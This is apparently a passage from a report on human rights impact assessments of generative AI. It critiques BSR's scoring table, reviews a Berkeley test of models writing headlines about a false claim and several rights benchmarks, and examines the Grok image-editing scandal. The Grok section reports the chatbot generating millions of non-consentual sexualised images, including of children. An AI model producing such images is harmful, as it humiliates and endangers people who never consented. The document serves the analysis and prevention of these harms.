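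BSR divides the industry into five stages. Suppliers provide the data that foundation model developers use to train general-purpose models. Downstream developers build applications on those models, and deployers offer the applications to individual users, who are the last stage. One company can be in several stages. OpenAI, for example, is in the first four with ChatGPT. The assessment excludes the makers of chips and data centres.

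In one of BSR's hypothetical examples, a supplier's data includes some Standard Arabic but very little Palestinian Arabic. The model's developer tests the model in Standard Arabic but not in the dialect. Another company builds a chatbot on the model and advertises it as "intelligent in any language you can imagine". Public bodies then use the chatbot to explain welfare benefits without checking its answers in Palestinian Arabic, and it gives applicants false instructions that delay their payments. Any of the four organisations could have noticed the problem, and each could plausibly blame another.

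BSR groups the most salient harms under six headings: discrimination, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought. It warns that particular uses may affect other rights.

### What BSR found about model developers

The developer of a foundation model is several steps removed from most of its users and often can't know what they will use it for. BSR therefore concludes that it may be neither possible nor appropriate to address every risk in the model itself. A chatbot for children should never write "I will kill you", but a novelist may need that line, so a model trained to refuse it everywhere would be less useful for fiction. This argument is convincing for harms that depend on context, but much weaker for help with a mass-casualty weapon, which hardly any legitimate application needs, and for developers that also run the finished product.

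BSR also criticises how developers test their models. Developers may test for too few risks, or find a problem and leave the model largely unchanged. BSR observes that many evaluations focus on a model's capabilities instead of its effects on people and society. Developers who forget this limitation, or don't explain it when they publish results, can give themselves and their customers a false sense of security.

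BSR recommends that developers publish system cards, write guidance for companies that build on their models, and check the pay and working conditions of the people who label their data. It also recommends that they consider releasing models in phases and screening companies that want access.

BSR thinks a foundation model developer will rarely cause a harm alone, so most disputes will be about whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. BSR would decide this largely on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it had adequate safeguards. This rewards prevention, since a developer with adequate safeguards is less likely to owe a remedy, but it leaves the injured person no better off. Where several companies owe a remedy, BSR proposes that one of them be the single point of contact. That would help someone who finds a fake picture of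 herself and does not know which company to approach.

BSR did not score the harms in this study. It expected the scope of almost any harm to be very large because generative AI has so many users, while scale and remediability varied from case to case. It left out likelihood because an estimate for the whole industry would be less informative than one for a specific product. BSR's scoring table is better suited to a company assessing a single model, which would have more information.

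### The seven steps and the scoring table

BSR's process has seven steps. The assessor decides what to assess, gets the relevant teams to cooperate, gathers documents and test results, and interviews staff and, where feasible, outsiders who can speak for the people affected. In the fifth step, the assessor goes through a list of all internationally recognised human rights and writes down how the product could affect each. The assessor then scores and ranks these impacts, and finally recommends action based on how the company is involved and how much leverage it has.

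Going through the whole list of rights is useful because an assessor who starts from a company's existing catalogue of AI risks will tend to find risks the company had already thought of.

In the sixth step, the assessor judges the three parts of severity (scope, scale and remediability) and then likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine the impact's salience. The table below condenses BSR's criteria. BSR describes the levels in words and treats numerical scores as optional, so the numbers in the first column are one way to score the levels.

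| Score | Scope: who is affected | Scale: how serious it is for each person | Remediability: whether remedy restores people | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest share of the relevant population | Indirect or minimal harm | It would | 0–10% |
| 2 | A limited share | Indirect or moderate harm | It is likely to | 10–40% |
| 3 | A majority | Direct or serious harm | It may help to | 40–70% |
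| 4 | A larger majority | Lasting harm | It rarely can | 70–90% |
| 5 | A significant part or all | Irreversible harm | It will not | 90–100% |

BSR chose five levels because companies commonly use five in their ordinary risk management. It adapts the criteria for each client and may, for example, replace the shares of a population with numbers that suit the product's reach. BSR writes that severity plus likelihood equals salience, but it doesn't explain how to combine four scores into one, either in its account of this step or in the table.

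### Two rules, two rankings

In a hypothetical example, a developer scores two possible impacts of a new model. Impact A is stereotyped output, such as stories in which nurses are always women and criminals are always foreign. It reaches most users and is almost certain to happen, but the harm to each person is moderate and fairly easy to correct. It scores 4 for scope, 2 for scale, 2 for remediability and 5 for likelihood. Impact B is help with a mass-casualty attack. It scores 5 on each of the three severity factors (scope, scale and remediability) and 1 for likelihood.

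The simplest rule is to add all four scores. A gets 13 and B gets 16, so the developer deals with the attack first. Another common rule is to average the three severity scores and multiply the result by likelihood. A then gets 13.3 (8 divided by 3, times 5) and B gets 5 (5 times 1), so the developer deals with the stereotypes first.

Even a rule that only adds scores can give either answer. If the developer averages the severity scores before adding likelihood, a natural reading of "severity plus likelihood", A gets 7.7 and B gets 6.

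| Rule | Impact A: stereotypes | Impact B: attack | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four scores | 13 | 16 | B |
| Mean severity plus likelihood | 7.7 | 6 | A |
| Mean severity times likelihood | 13.3 | 5 | A |

The factual judgments are the same in each row. When the developer adds all four scores, likelihood is one score among four. When it averages the three severity scores first, likelihood counts as much as those three together. How much a low probability should reduce the priority of a severe harm is a question of values, and whoever sets up the spreadsheet answers it, perhaps without noticing.

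Multiplying the scores is also technically flawed because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank the levels but do not measure the distance between them. A 4 for scale is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The developer could just as well number the severity levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, which keeps them in the same order. With likelihood unchanged, A would then score 60 (an average of 12, times 5) and B would score 100, which puts the attack back in first place.

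### The rule that severity is paramount

*Assessing Business-Related Impacts on Human Rights* (Tromp, 2016) quotes the United Nations guide, which calls severity "paramount". Likelihood is secondary under the guide, so B comes first, and multiplying severity by likelihood gives the wrong answer.

Adding all four scores ranks the impacts correctly here, but not in every case. Suppose the same model often gives dangerous medical advice in one language, and the developer scores this at 4, 4 and 4 for severity and 5 for likelihood. The total of 17 ranks the advice above the attack, although the attack is more severe on every factor. Averaging also lowers the severity scores of harms with few victims. A single killing, which the UN guide would count as severe, scores 1 for scope, 5 for scale and 5 for remediability. Its average is 3.7, so it ranks below an impact that scores 4 on all three.

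Dylan Tromp, who has worked on business and human rights for several UN agencies, designed a set of tables to follow the UN rule more closely. In the first, the assessor rates severity from the number of people affected and the gravity or permanence of the harm. In the second, the assessor adjusts the result for how vulnerable those people are, which BSR asks assessors to consider but does not score. The assessor considers probability last, and it has little influence. Any impact of high severity or above keeps the same priority at every probability greater than zero.

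Under Tromp's tables, the attack is "critical", the highest priority, however unlikely it is. Assuming the people affected are of average vulnerability, the stereotypes are a medium priority if the assessor considers them "not grave". If the assessor considers them "moderately grave", they rise two levels to "very high" because they affect more than 1,000 people. The attack ranks first either way, but the assessor's disputable judgment of gravity greatly affects how urgently the developer treats the stereotypes.

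### Weak points in the scales

BSR's lowest likelihood band runs from zero to 10 per cent, so a harm with a one in eleven chance of happening gets the same score as one with a one in a million chance. Most of the catastrophes that concern frontier developers probably fall in this band. A new safeguard that cut the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent would be extremely valuable, but the likelihood score would stay at 1.

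As Tromp points out, a likelihood score also means little without a time period. A harm with a 3 per cent chance in any one year has about a 14 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years, which moves it from the first band to the second. In Myanmar, BSR looked five years ahead, but its general table sets no period. For a chatbot, the assessor must also decide whether the percentage refers to a single conversation or the whole service. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong and people hold ten million conversations a day, the harm happens about ten times a day. It scores 1 for a single conversation and 5 for the whole service.

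Scope has a similar problem, because BSR measures it as a share of the "relevant population". A hospital that tried a model on forty patients and harmed all of them would get a scope score of 5, while a chatbot that harmed ten million of its billion users, or 1 per cent, would get a 1. Using shares has some merit, since a head count could overlook a small community that loses everything, but the UN guide defines scope as the number of people affected. The assessor also has a lot of freedom in choosing the population. If the ten million were all the users who speak a particular language, measuring against that group instead of all users would raise the score from 1 to 5, though the harm would be the same.

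Irreversible harm gets the top score for both scale and remediability, so its irreversibility is counted twice. The attack gets two of its 5s because death is irreversible. If the developer counted only the higher of the two scores, the totals for A and B would both be 11. The wording for scale also mixes how bad a harm is with how long it lasts. A tiny permanent scar fits both the lowest level, because the harm is minimal, and the highest, because it is irreversible.

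The table is least useful for comparing catastrophes with each other. An attack that poisons a town of 5,000 people and a pandemic that reaches most of the world can both score 5, 5, 5 and 1 if the assessor uses the town as the relevant population for the attack and the world for the pandemic. A developer that has to divide its staff between work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over its own models could easily give all three risks the same scores.

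The result also depends on how the assessor describes an impact. BSR warns about cumulative impacts, which build up over time. One stereotyped picture does little damage, but years of such pictures might contribute to a rise in violence against women. An assessor who scores the violence instead of the picture should raise the scores for scale and remediability but lower the score for likelihood, since the link to violence is much less certain than the stereotype itself.

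### BSR's caveats and some possible repairs

BSR describes assessing human rights impacts as "more of an art than a science", and notes that calculating the probability of a risk can be impossible. The harm done by a general-purpose chatbot varies so much with context that assessors may have to judge it broadly, and they should not let numbers override professional judgement. BSR adds that human rights assessments are not always suitable when a company needs to quantify a risk, do not replace technical tests, and may miss effects on society as a whole.

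These warnings are sensible, but they mostly concern the accuracy of the scores. A and B change places even if all eight scores are accurate. Professional judgement may well correct an absurd ranking, but a manager who sees only the final list would not know it needed correcting.

Some of the faults are easy to fix. BSR already adapts the table for its clients, so it could divide the lowest likelihood band by factors of ten (one in 10, one in 100 and so on) and state the period and the unit. Nobody has good data to distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of an attack from a one in a million chance, so the choice of band would often be a guess. Finer bands would still let a developer record that a safeguard had made an attack much less likely. Scope could use numbers of people, also rising by factors of ten. The top category would need to start higher than the one in Tromp's table, which starts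 at just over 1,000 people, because almost any fault in a popular chatbot would affect that many. Tromp puts gravity and permanence on a single scale, which avoids counting irreversible harm twice.

To settle the order of A and B, a developer could rank by severity first and use likelihood only to order impacts of similar severity. The European Commission gives this advice in its industry guides, Tromp reports, and it fits the UN rule well. Its weakness is that a remote catastrophe always ranks above a serious harm that is happening now. Tromp would let a company drop a very severe impact only after showing that it will certainly not occur. Hardly anyone could show that about a general-purpose model, so imagined disasters would fill the top of the list.

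A more radical fix is to stop doing arithmetic on the scores and use only the order of the severity levels, as Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) do in *AI Harmonics* to rank types of AI harm. They took incidents from a public collection, had people outside the companies judge the harms, and measured how concentrated each type of harm was at particular levels of severity. Political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent, and the ranking stayed stable when they varied the order of severity and added errors to the judgements. They also checked their measure against an older one from cybersecurity. That check adds little because, by their account, each measure is a linear transformation of the other when both use the same rankings, so the two were bound to agree.

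The method of Vei and colleagues would help with impact A, since there are many recorded cases of stereotyped output to judge. It would not help much with impact B, because a record of past incidents cannot include an attack that has never happened, and the main purpose of assessing a model before release is to prevent harms that have not happened yet.

A developer can also avoid some of these choices. Under the Guiding Principles, a company needs to rank its impacts only when it cannot address them all at once. Biological weapons and bias usually require different specialists, and a large developer can afford both. It could set aside a fixed share of its safety budget for severe but unlikely harms, spend the rest on harms that are already common, and rank the harms in each group separately. The size of that share is still a value judgement, but one that somebody has to make openly.

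Impacts on the two lists will sometimes need the same resource, such as the last few weeks of testing before a launch. The assessor should then give managers all four scores for each impact, with the reasons for them, and rank the impacts under more than one rule to see whether the choice of rule changes the order. If it does, as with A and B, the managers should decide which harm to address first and publish their reasons, so that the people left waiting can challenge them.

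## Testing language models against two rights: the Berkeley study

BSR's scoring table relies on an assessor's judgement of how serious and how likely a harm is. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), Raman, Chabot and Popken of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to base part of that judgement on tests of the model. They turned the UN severity factors into measurements and applied them to five language models that wrote headlines about a false political claim.

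### From severity factors to measurements

The method has three stages. An evaluator starts with a real setting, such as a newsroom or a bank that uses a model to assess loan applicants, and works out which tasks there could affect people's rights. The evaluator gives priority to tasks that are common, affect many people, or affect especially vulnerable people.

Next, the evaluator decides what counts as a bad output and designs the measurements. The evaluator uses the rate of bad outputs as a proxy for likelihood, a grade of how bad each one is as a proxy for scale, and differences in how the model treats social groups as a proxy for scope. The UN guide instead measures scope by the number of people affected.

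Raman and colleagues did not measure remediability, because they reasoned that it depends on who uses the model and not on the output. A newspaper with careful editors can catch a false headline that an automated news site would publish within seconds. The evaluator considers remediability only in the last stage, when judging the risk to each right on all four factors. This is sensible, but it means that testing a model alone can't establish the full severity of a harm.

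### Fourteen articles about one false claim

In a presidential debate on 10 September 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The moderators corrected this false claim on air, but it spread quickly. Raman and colleagues tested headlines because newsrooms already use language models to write them and many people read only the headline.

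The researchers collected 14 English-language articles from the days around the debate, each from a different outlet. Six outlets were national, four international and three local to Ohio. The last was the Haitian Times, which serves the Haitian diaspora. The editorial stances came from the articles, whose sources ranged from Fox to the New York Times. The prompts never asked a model to take a political side.

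Each of the 12 prompts asked for a headline for the article. They varied in whether they specified Associated Press style, whether they asked for a summary, and whether they asked for something "clear, unbiased", "factual, informative" or neither. That gave 168 combinations of article and prompt for each model. The researchers dropped a sixth model, Grok, because its headlines rarely made sense. Developers have since replaced all five remaining models with much stronger ones, so the results are mainly useful for judging the method.

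### How the researchers scored the headlines

Two of the authors labelled 120 generated headlines and the 14 originals by hand. They answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it called Trump's statement false, and rated its political lean on a five-point scale. Their agreement on the yes-or-no questions averaged 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A keyword search then labelled the full set, but it matched the human labels only 79 per cent of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

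For access to information, the researchers sorted headlines about false claims into three groups. Some explicitly correct the claim by stating that it is false. Others correct it implicitly, for example by mentioning that officials deny it. The rest do not correct it, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets".

For freedom of thought, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place each headline on a scale from left-leaning to right-leaning. They then checked whether the model had exaggerated or reversed the original headline's lean. The software's placements correlated with the human ratings at 0.76, about as closely as the two annotators' ratings correlated with each other.

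### Access to information

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that mention ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% |

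Overall, 18.5 per cent of headlines left the claim uncorrected. Raman and colleagues considered Claude the strongest model because it made the most explicit corrections, although GPT-4o failed to correct the claim slightly less often. They worried that Claude's failures were the most likely to mention Haitians, but the last column gives a share of each model's failures, and Claude had few. Multiplying the last two columns shows that 10 per cent of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 17 per cent for Llama.

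Raman and colleagues rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood. They thought remedy would be limited because someone who sees a headline on social media may never see the correction.

Four of the 14 original headlines, which were written by people, also failed to correct the claim. That rate, 29 per cent, is higher than any model's. One of the four, in the Toledo Blade, was about efforts to welcome immigrants in Findlay, another Ohio city, and did not mention the claim. The study's examples of failure include a generated headline, presumably for the same story, that reads "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy". Raman and colleagues argue that leaving out the claim can hide an important public event. That concern is fair for a report on the debate, but much less so for a story about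 another city.

### Freedom of thought

The models significantly exaggerated the original's political lean in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini exaggerated most often (5.8 per cent) and Claude least (0.5 per cent), though Claude had the most reversals (0.8 per cent). All five models mentioned ethnicity 58 to 69 percentage points more often than the human headlines did.

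Raman and colleagues rated this risk as high in scale, medium in scope and high in likelihood, with little chance of remedy because first impressions are hard to change. Oddly, political shifts in about 3 per cent of headlines contributed to a "high" likelihood, while an 18.5 per cent failure rate led to only a "medium" for access to information. The frequent mentions of ethnicity may explain the difference, but the authors set no thresholds for turning percentages into ratings, so the final ratings depend on judgement, as they do in BSR's table.

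The two tests can also conflict. The Columbus Dispatch wrote about how Haitians and other residents of Springfield were responding to the debate, and one model's headline for the article was "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The study lists this as a reversal of political lean, and so as a risk to freedom of thought. But the headline also includes a warning that the claims lack support, which the test for access to information rewards. Conversely, a model that copied the slant of a Russia Today article would do well on the test for freedom of thought. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that human headlines have their own biases and that departing from them is not always harmful.

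### From an error rate to an effect on a right

The study measured only how often the models wrote uncorrected headlines, and no readers took part. For such a headline to harm someone, it has to get past any editor, people have to read it, and it has to change what they believe or how they treat Haitians. With the same model, the published rate would be 18.5 per cent on a site without editors and under 2 per cent on a site whose editors fixed nine in ten of these headlines.

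The researchers also decided for themselves what to count as harm. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) describes HUDERIA, a proposed method for assessing AI systems in which rightsholders or their proxies would help judge severity. Haitians in Springfield might have cared more about whether a headline would bring threats to their children's school than about its political lean.

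Testing a general-purpose model on one incident in one profession is not enough to rate it, and Raman and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They designed the method for a company assessing a particular use. Even within journalism, a model that handles a famous, widely debunked claim well may do worse with a local rumour that no reporter has checked.

The study shows that a developer can turn a named right into a repeatable test and compare models on it. For example, a developer could run the headline test on a new model before release to see whether it corrects the claim more often than the old one. The comparison is useful even if nobody knows exactly how many readers an improvement would protect.

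### Newer tests of other rights

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) covers all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers put 1,124 questions to four models and judged whether each answer upheld the relevant right. Grok's answers conflicted with it 42 per cent of the time, Gemini's 36 per cent, ChatGPT's 11 per cent and those of Fanar, a Qatari model, 10 per cent. Another 12.5 per cent of Fanar's responses were impossible to judge, many because a filter had blocked them. The researchers wrote the questions to put the models under pressure and caution that the rates do not describe everyday use.

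Some of the study's labels are debatable. One question asked whether the state could detain a person who had made credible public death threats but committed no violence. Grok and Gemini supported detention, and the annotators marked both wrong because they read Article 9 as forbidding detention for predicted conduct. But Article 9 prohibits arbitrary detention, and in many countries the threat itself is a crime. The two annotators had also written the questions. Their agreement of 0.80 shows that they applied the same standard, but it doesn't show whether other human rights lawyers would accept that standard.

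In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, a pilot on the right to water, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models can reason about human rights law. They gave models scenarios, such as an informal settlement with dry standpipes, and asked which obligation the state had breached, which law applied and what remedies would fit. Gemini 3 did best, with 58 per cent. Two people judged whether 40 of the proposed sets of remedies were adequate, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.02). Raman and colleagues left out remediability because it depends on the user, but this result suggests that remedies would be difficult to score anyway.

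*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful of the new tests for a release review, because it measures whether people can safely follow a model's advice. It uses 400 messages from fictional people who have a right on paper but cannot use it, based on reports by the UN and human rights groups. In one, a woman in the Middle East is under pressure to marry her rapist, and models suggested calling the police, who might endanger her further. The best of 15 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.4 out of 5 for understanding people's situations but only 3.1 for the safety of its advice. Another AI model scored the answers, and on a sample its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned.

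A test can provide evidence about a right without naming it. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models recognised risks to children, such as an adult seeking help to manipulate or isolate a child, and found failure rates from 2 to 58 per cent. A human rights assessor could use those results directly.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right it names

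A test described as a measure of discrimination or free expression may not measure either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests of the same concept often ranked the models differently. For BBQ, a widely used test of bias, the rankings by accuracy were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The right answer to many BBQ questions is that the text doesn't give enough information, so a model can fail because it reasons poorly as well as because it is biased. A developer that relied on BBQ alone could therefore conclude that a model is less biased when it is only better at reasoning.

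Weak agreement between two tests means that one score cannot stand for a whole right. Both tests may still be sound, because a concept such as bias has several parts. Developers of rights-based tests could make the same check by running two tests of, say, the right to work on the same models. They should also have independent lawyers and affected people label a sample of the answers, and follow some real uses to see whether worse scores go with more harm. AI tests in general often lack such validation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition or had none, and almost half came with no evidence or argument that they measured what they were meant to.

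### How many settings a frontier model would need

Results in one language or country may not hold in another. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in eight languages about government actions that restricted rights. On a scale from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement), GPT-3.5 averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios. Some models also took different positions when they wrote a paragraph instead of choosing a number.

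People also use the models in different ways. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about law, education and journalism. In Singapore, for example, a chatbot gives legal information to people in small claims tribunals, where nobody has a lawyer who might notice a mistake. No AI company Popken and Raman spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

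Nobody has established how many settings are enough, but we can make a rough estimate of the labelling work. Suppose a developer picks 20 fields, such as medicine, policing and journalism, with three tasks in each, and tests every task in ten countries. That makes 600 settings, compared with one in the Berkeley study. In each setting, two local people might each label 120 outputs drawn from ten incidents. At two minutes per output, the labelling would take 4,800 hours, or about three people working for a year.

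A frontier developer could afford that, or it could start with the 60 settings where failure would be most severe, which would take 480 hours. Finding the right people would probably be harder than paying them. Iranmanesh and colleagues recruited 57 people from 37 countries through international student networks, and still checked only half of their scenarios. Students abroad can recognise a situation from home but may not be living in it. For later models, the developer could reuse most of the tests and have local people check a fresh sample to confirm that the automatic scoring still matched their judgement.

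## Grok's image editing and the rules that require rights assessments of AI

Some harms take little testing to find. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a feature that altered photographs on request. A tester with a few photographs of consenting colleagues could have learned in an afternoon whether Grok would edit them to make the people appear undressed. Within days of the feature's release, users of X, xAI's social network, were asking Grok to do this to photographs of women and children.

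### Nine days of pictures

Users of X asked Grok's account to alter photographs of women by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

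The three journalists, writing for the New York Times, used AI models to pick out sexual pictures of women among 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million such pictures over the whole period, or 41 per cent of the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that about 65 per cent were sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

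The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate separates people who consented from those who did not, and both leave out images made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Even so, the numbers are far larger than any before them. For comparison, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

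Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others were ordinary users of X. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over similar pictures. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one teenager's abusers started from photographs in her school yearbook and from a homecoming dance. A girl can appear in a yearbook without having an X account, so most of the people at risk were rightsholders who had not asked Grok for anything.

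### Where the severity factors would have put this harm

An assessor who applied the UN severity factors before the release would have ranked this harm near the top. Its scale is high, because a fake sexual picture can humiliate and frighten someone in front of her classmates, colleagues or family. Its scope could be very large, because X initially let people use the feature for free and published the results. Its remediability is low, because X can delete a post but not the copies other people have saved.

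This harm was foreseeable, even allowing for hindsight. Apps for undressing people in photographs already existed, and deepfake forums had shown how many people wanted such pictures. An assessor could have predicted with near certainty that some users would try to use Grok to undress strangers, though nobody could have predicted three million images.

Suppose the assessor uses BSR's scoring table and gives the harm 4 for scale, 4 for remediability and 5 for likelihood. Scope scores only 1, because the table measures it as a share of the relevant population, and the people in a few million pictures are a small share of everyone with a photograph online. The four scores add up to 14. The three severity scores average 3, which gives 8 if the assessor adds likelihood and 15 if she multiplies by it. The harm ranks above the stereotyped stories in the earlier example under all three rules, and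 above help with a mass-casualty attack under two of them. Tromp's tables, which count people instead of shares, would make it at least a "very high" priority.

A release review that covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would not have ranked this harm. A review that starts only when a developer finishes a new model could also have missed it, because the harm came from a new feature in an existing product.

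### What the companies had assessed

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that the companies had completed a privacy assessment of the previous version of Grok's image generator. Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* reports that they did not assess the new version until it was in use.

X had also published three annual risk reports under EU law. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal researcher, examined them for a forthcoming study and found that none assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". To protect minors, X concentrated on controlling what they could reach on the platform and on age checks, which do not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

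xAI may have done other work that it has not published. But Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents which put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A team of that size would have struggled to assess much of anything.

### What changed afterwards

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we" had found "lapses in safeguards" and were urgently fixing them (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot may have written the post itself, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

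On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain features. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, though a paying user can harm someone just as badly. The following week X said that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

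In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

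### The investigations, and who is responsible

Canada has gone furthest. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out two complaints that Commissioner Dufresne opened on 15 January, one against each company. In June he found that both had broken federal privacy law. The companies had argued that users were responsible because they started the process by typing a request. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports Dufresne's reply that the companies were responsible because they provided the service that collected the personal information and made the pictures.

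In the terms of the Guiding Principles, the companies were claiming to be only directly linked to the harm. That claim is much harder to defend than it was for Facebook in Myanmar, because Facebook recommended posts that other people had written, whereas xAI's software made the pictures and its own account published them. The companies at least contributed to the harm, so they owe the people in the pictures a remedy.

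Dufresne recommended that X suspend the Grok function until it had proper privacy safeguards, and that the companies warn users of the risks before they post information about themselves. These steps would protect people in future but do little for those whose pictures are already circulating. The companies rejected his findings. He cannot effectively enforce the law against them and has asked for stronger powers, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

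Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. In October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age, so Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The European Commission's case, which also began in January, was still open in early December.

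On 23 November the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. In its complaint, Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards to attract users to a chatbot that was lagging behind its rivals, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company answered that the people who made the images had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively" to get around its protections. In the first days of January, however, a short request in plain words was enough to produce such images, though the company's description may fit some later cases.

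The company also says that offenders should face prosecution, and in July it sued one user. It sends reports of AI-made abuse images to NCMEC. But Harrison Dupré notes that, according to NCMEC, more than 90 per cent of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information.

### Who must assess rights, and when

Several laws and sets of guidance now deal with rights assessments of AI, but they differ in whom they bind and what happens to a company that ignores them.

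| Rule or guidance | Who should assess | When | Consequence of not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Every year, and before adding functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, if they use high-risk AI | Before first use, from December 2027 | Penalties that each member state sets |
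| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Before release and throughout the model's life | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | Any public body or company that chooses to | Throughout the system's life | None |
| OECD guidance on AI | Companies that supply, build or use AI | Continuously | No fine, but people can complain to a national contact point |
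| UK Joint Committee's proposals | Every company in the supply chain of a high-risk system | During design, development and deployment | Sanctions from a new regulator, if Parliament creates one |

### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 comes closest to what the Guiding Principles expect before a product launch. A very large platform must look for "systemic" risks from its service and related systems, including the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The preamble to the Act suggests judging a risk's severity by how many people it could affect, whether the damage is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These criteria are very close to scope and remediability in the Guiding Principles. The preamble also recommends involving groups that the service could affect, but only "where appropriate".

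The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it submitted a separate risk assessment of Grok's functions before introducing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Failing to assess a risk can therefore be a breach of the Act in itself. TikTok faces a similar accusation. In November 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view, which TikTok disputes, that the company had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw people into streams of videos about sadness or weight loss, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

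The main weakness is that the platform decides what its own assessment covers. Vergnolle analysed the three forms in which users can get Grok and concluded that each was either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, X had no basis for leaving Grok out of its assessment. She wants the Commission to state clearly that a platform may not omit services it has built into its product.

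Enforcement is also slow. Child abuse images are clearly illegal, but the Commission had not decided the case more than ten months after opening it. Vergnolle points out that US officials are pressing Europe to enforce the Act less strictly. She doubts that regulators who cannot act on these images will act on disinformation or addictive design.

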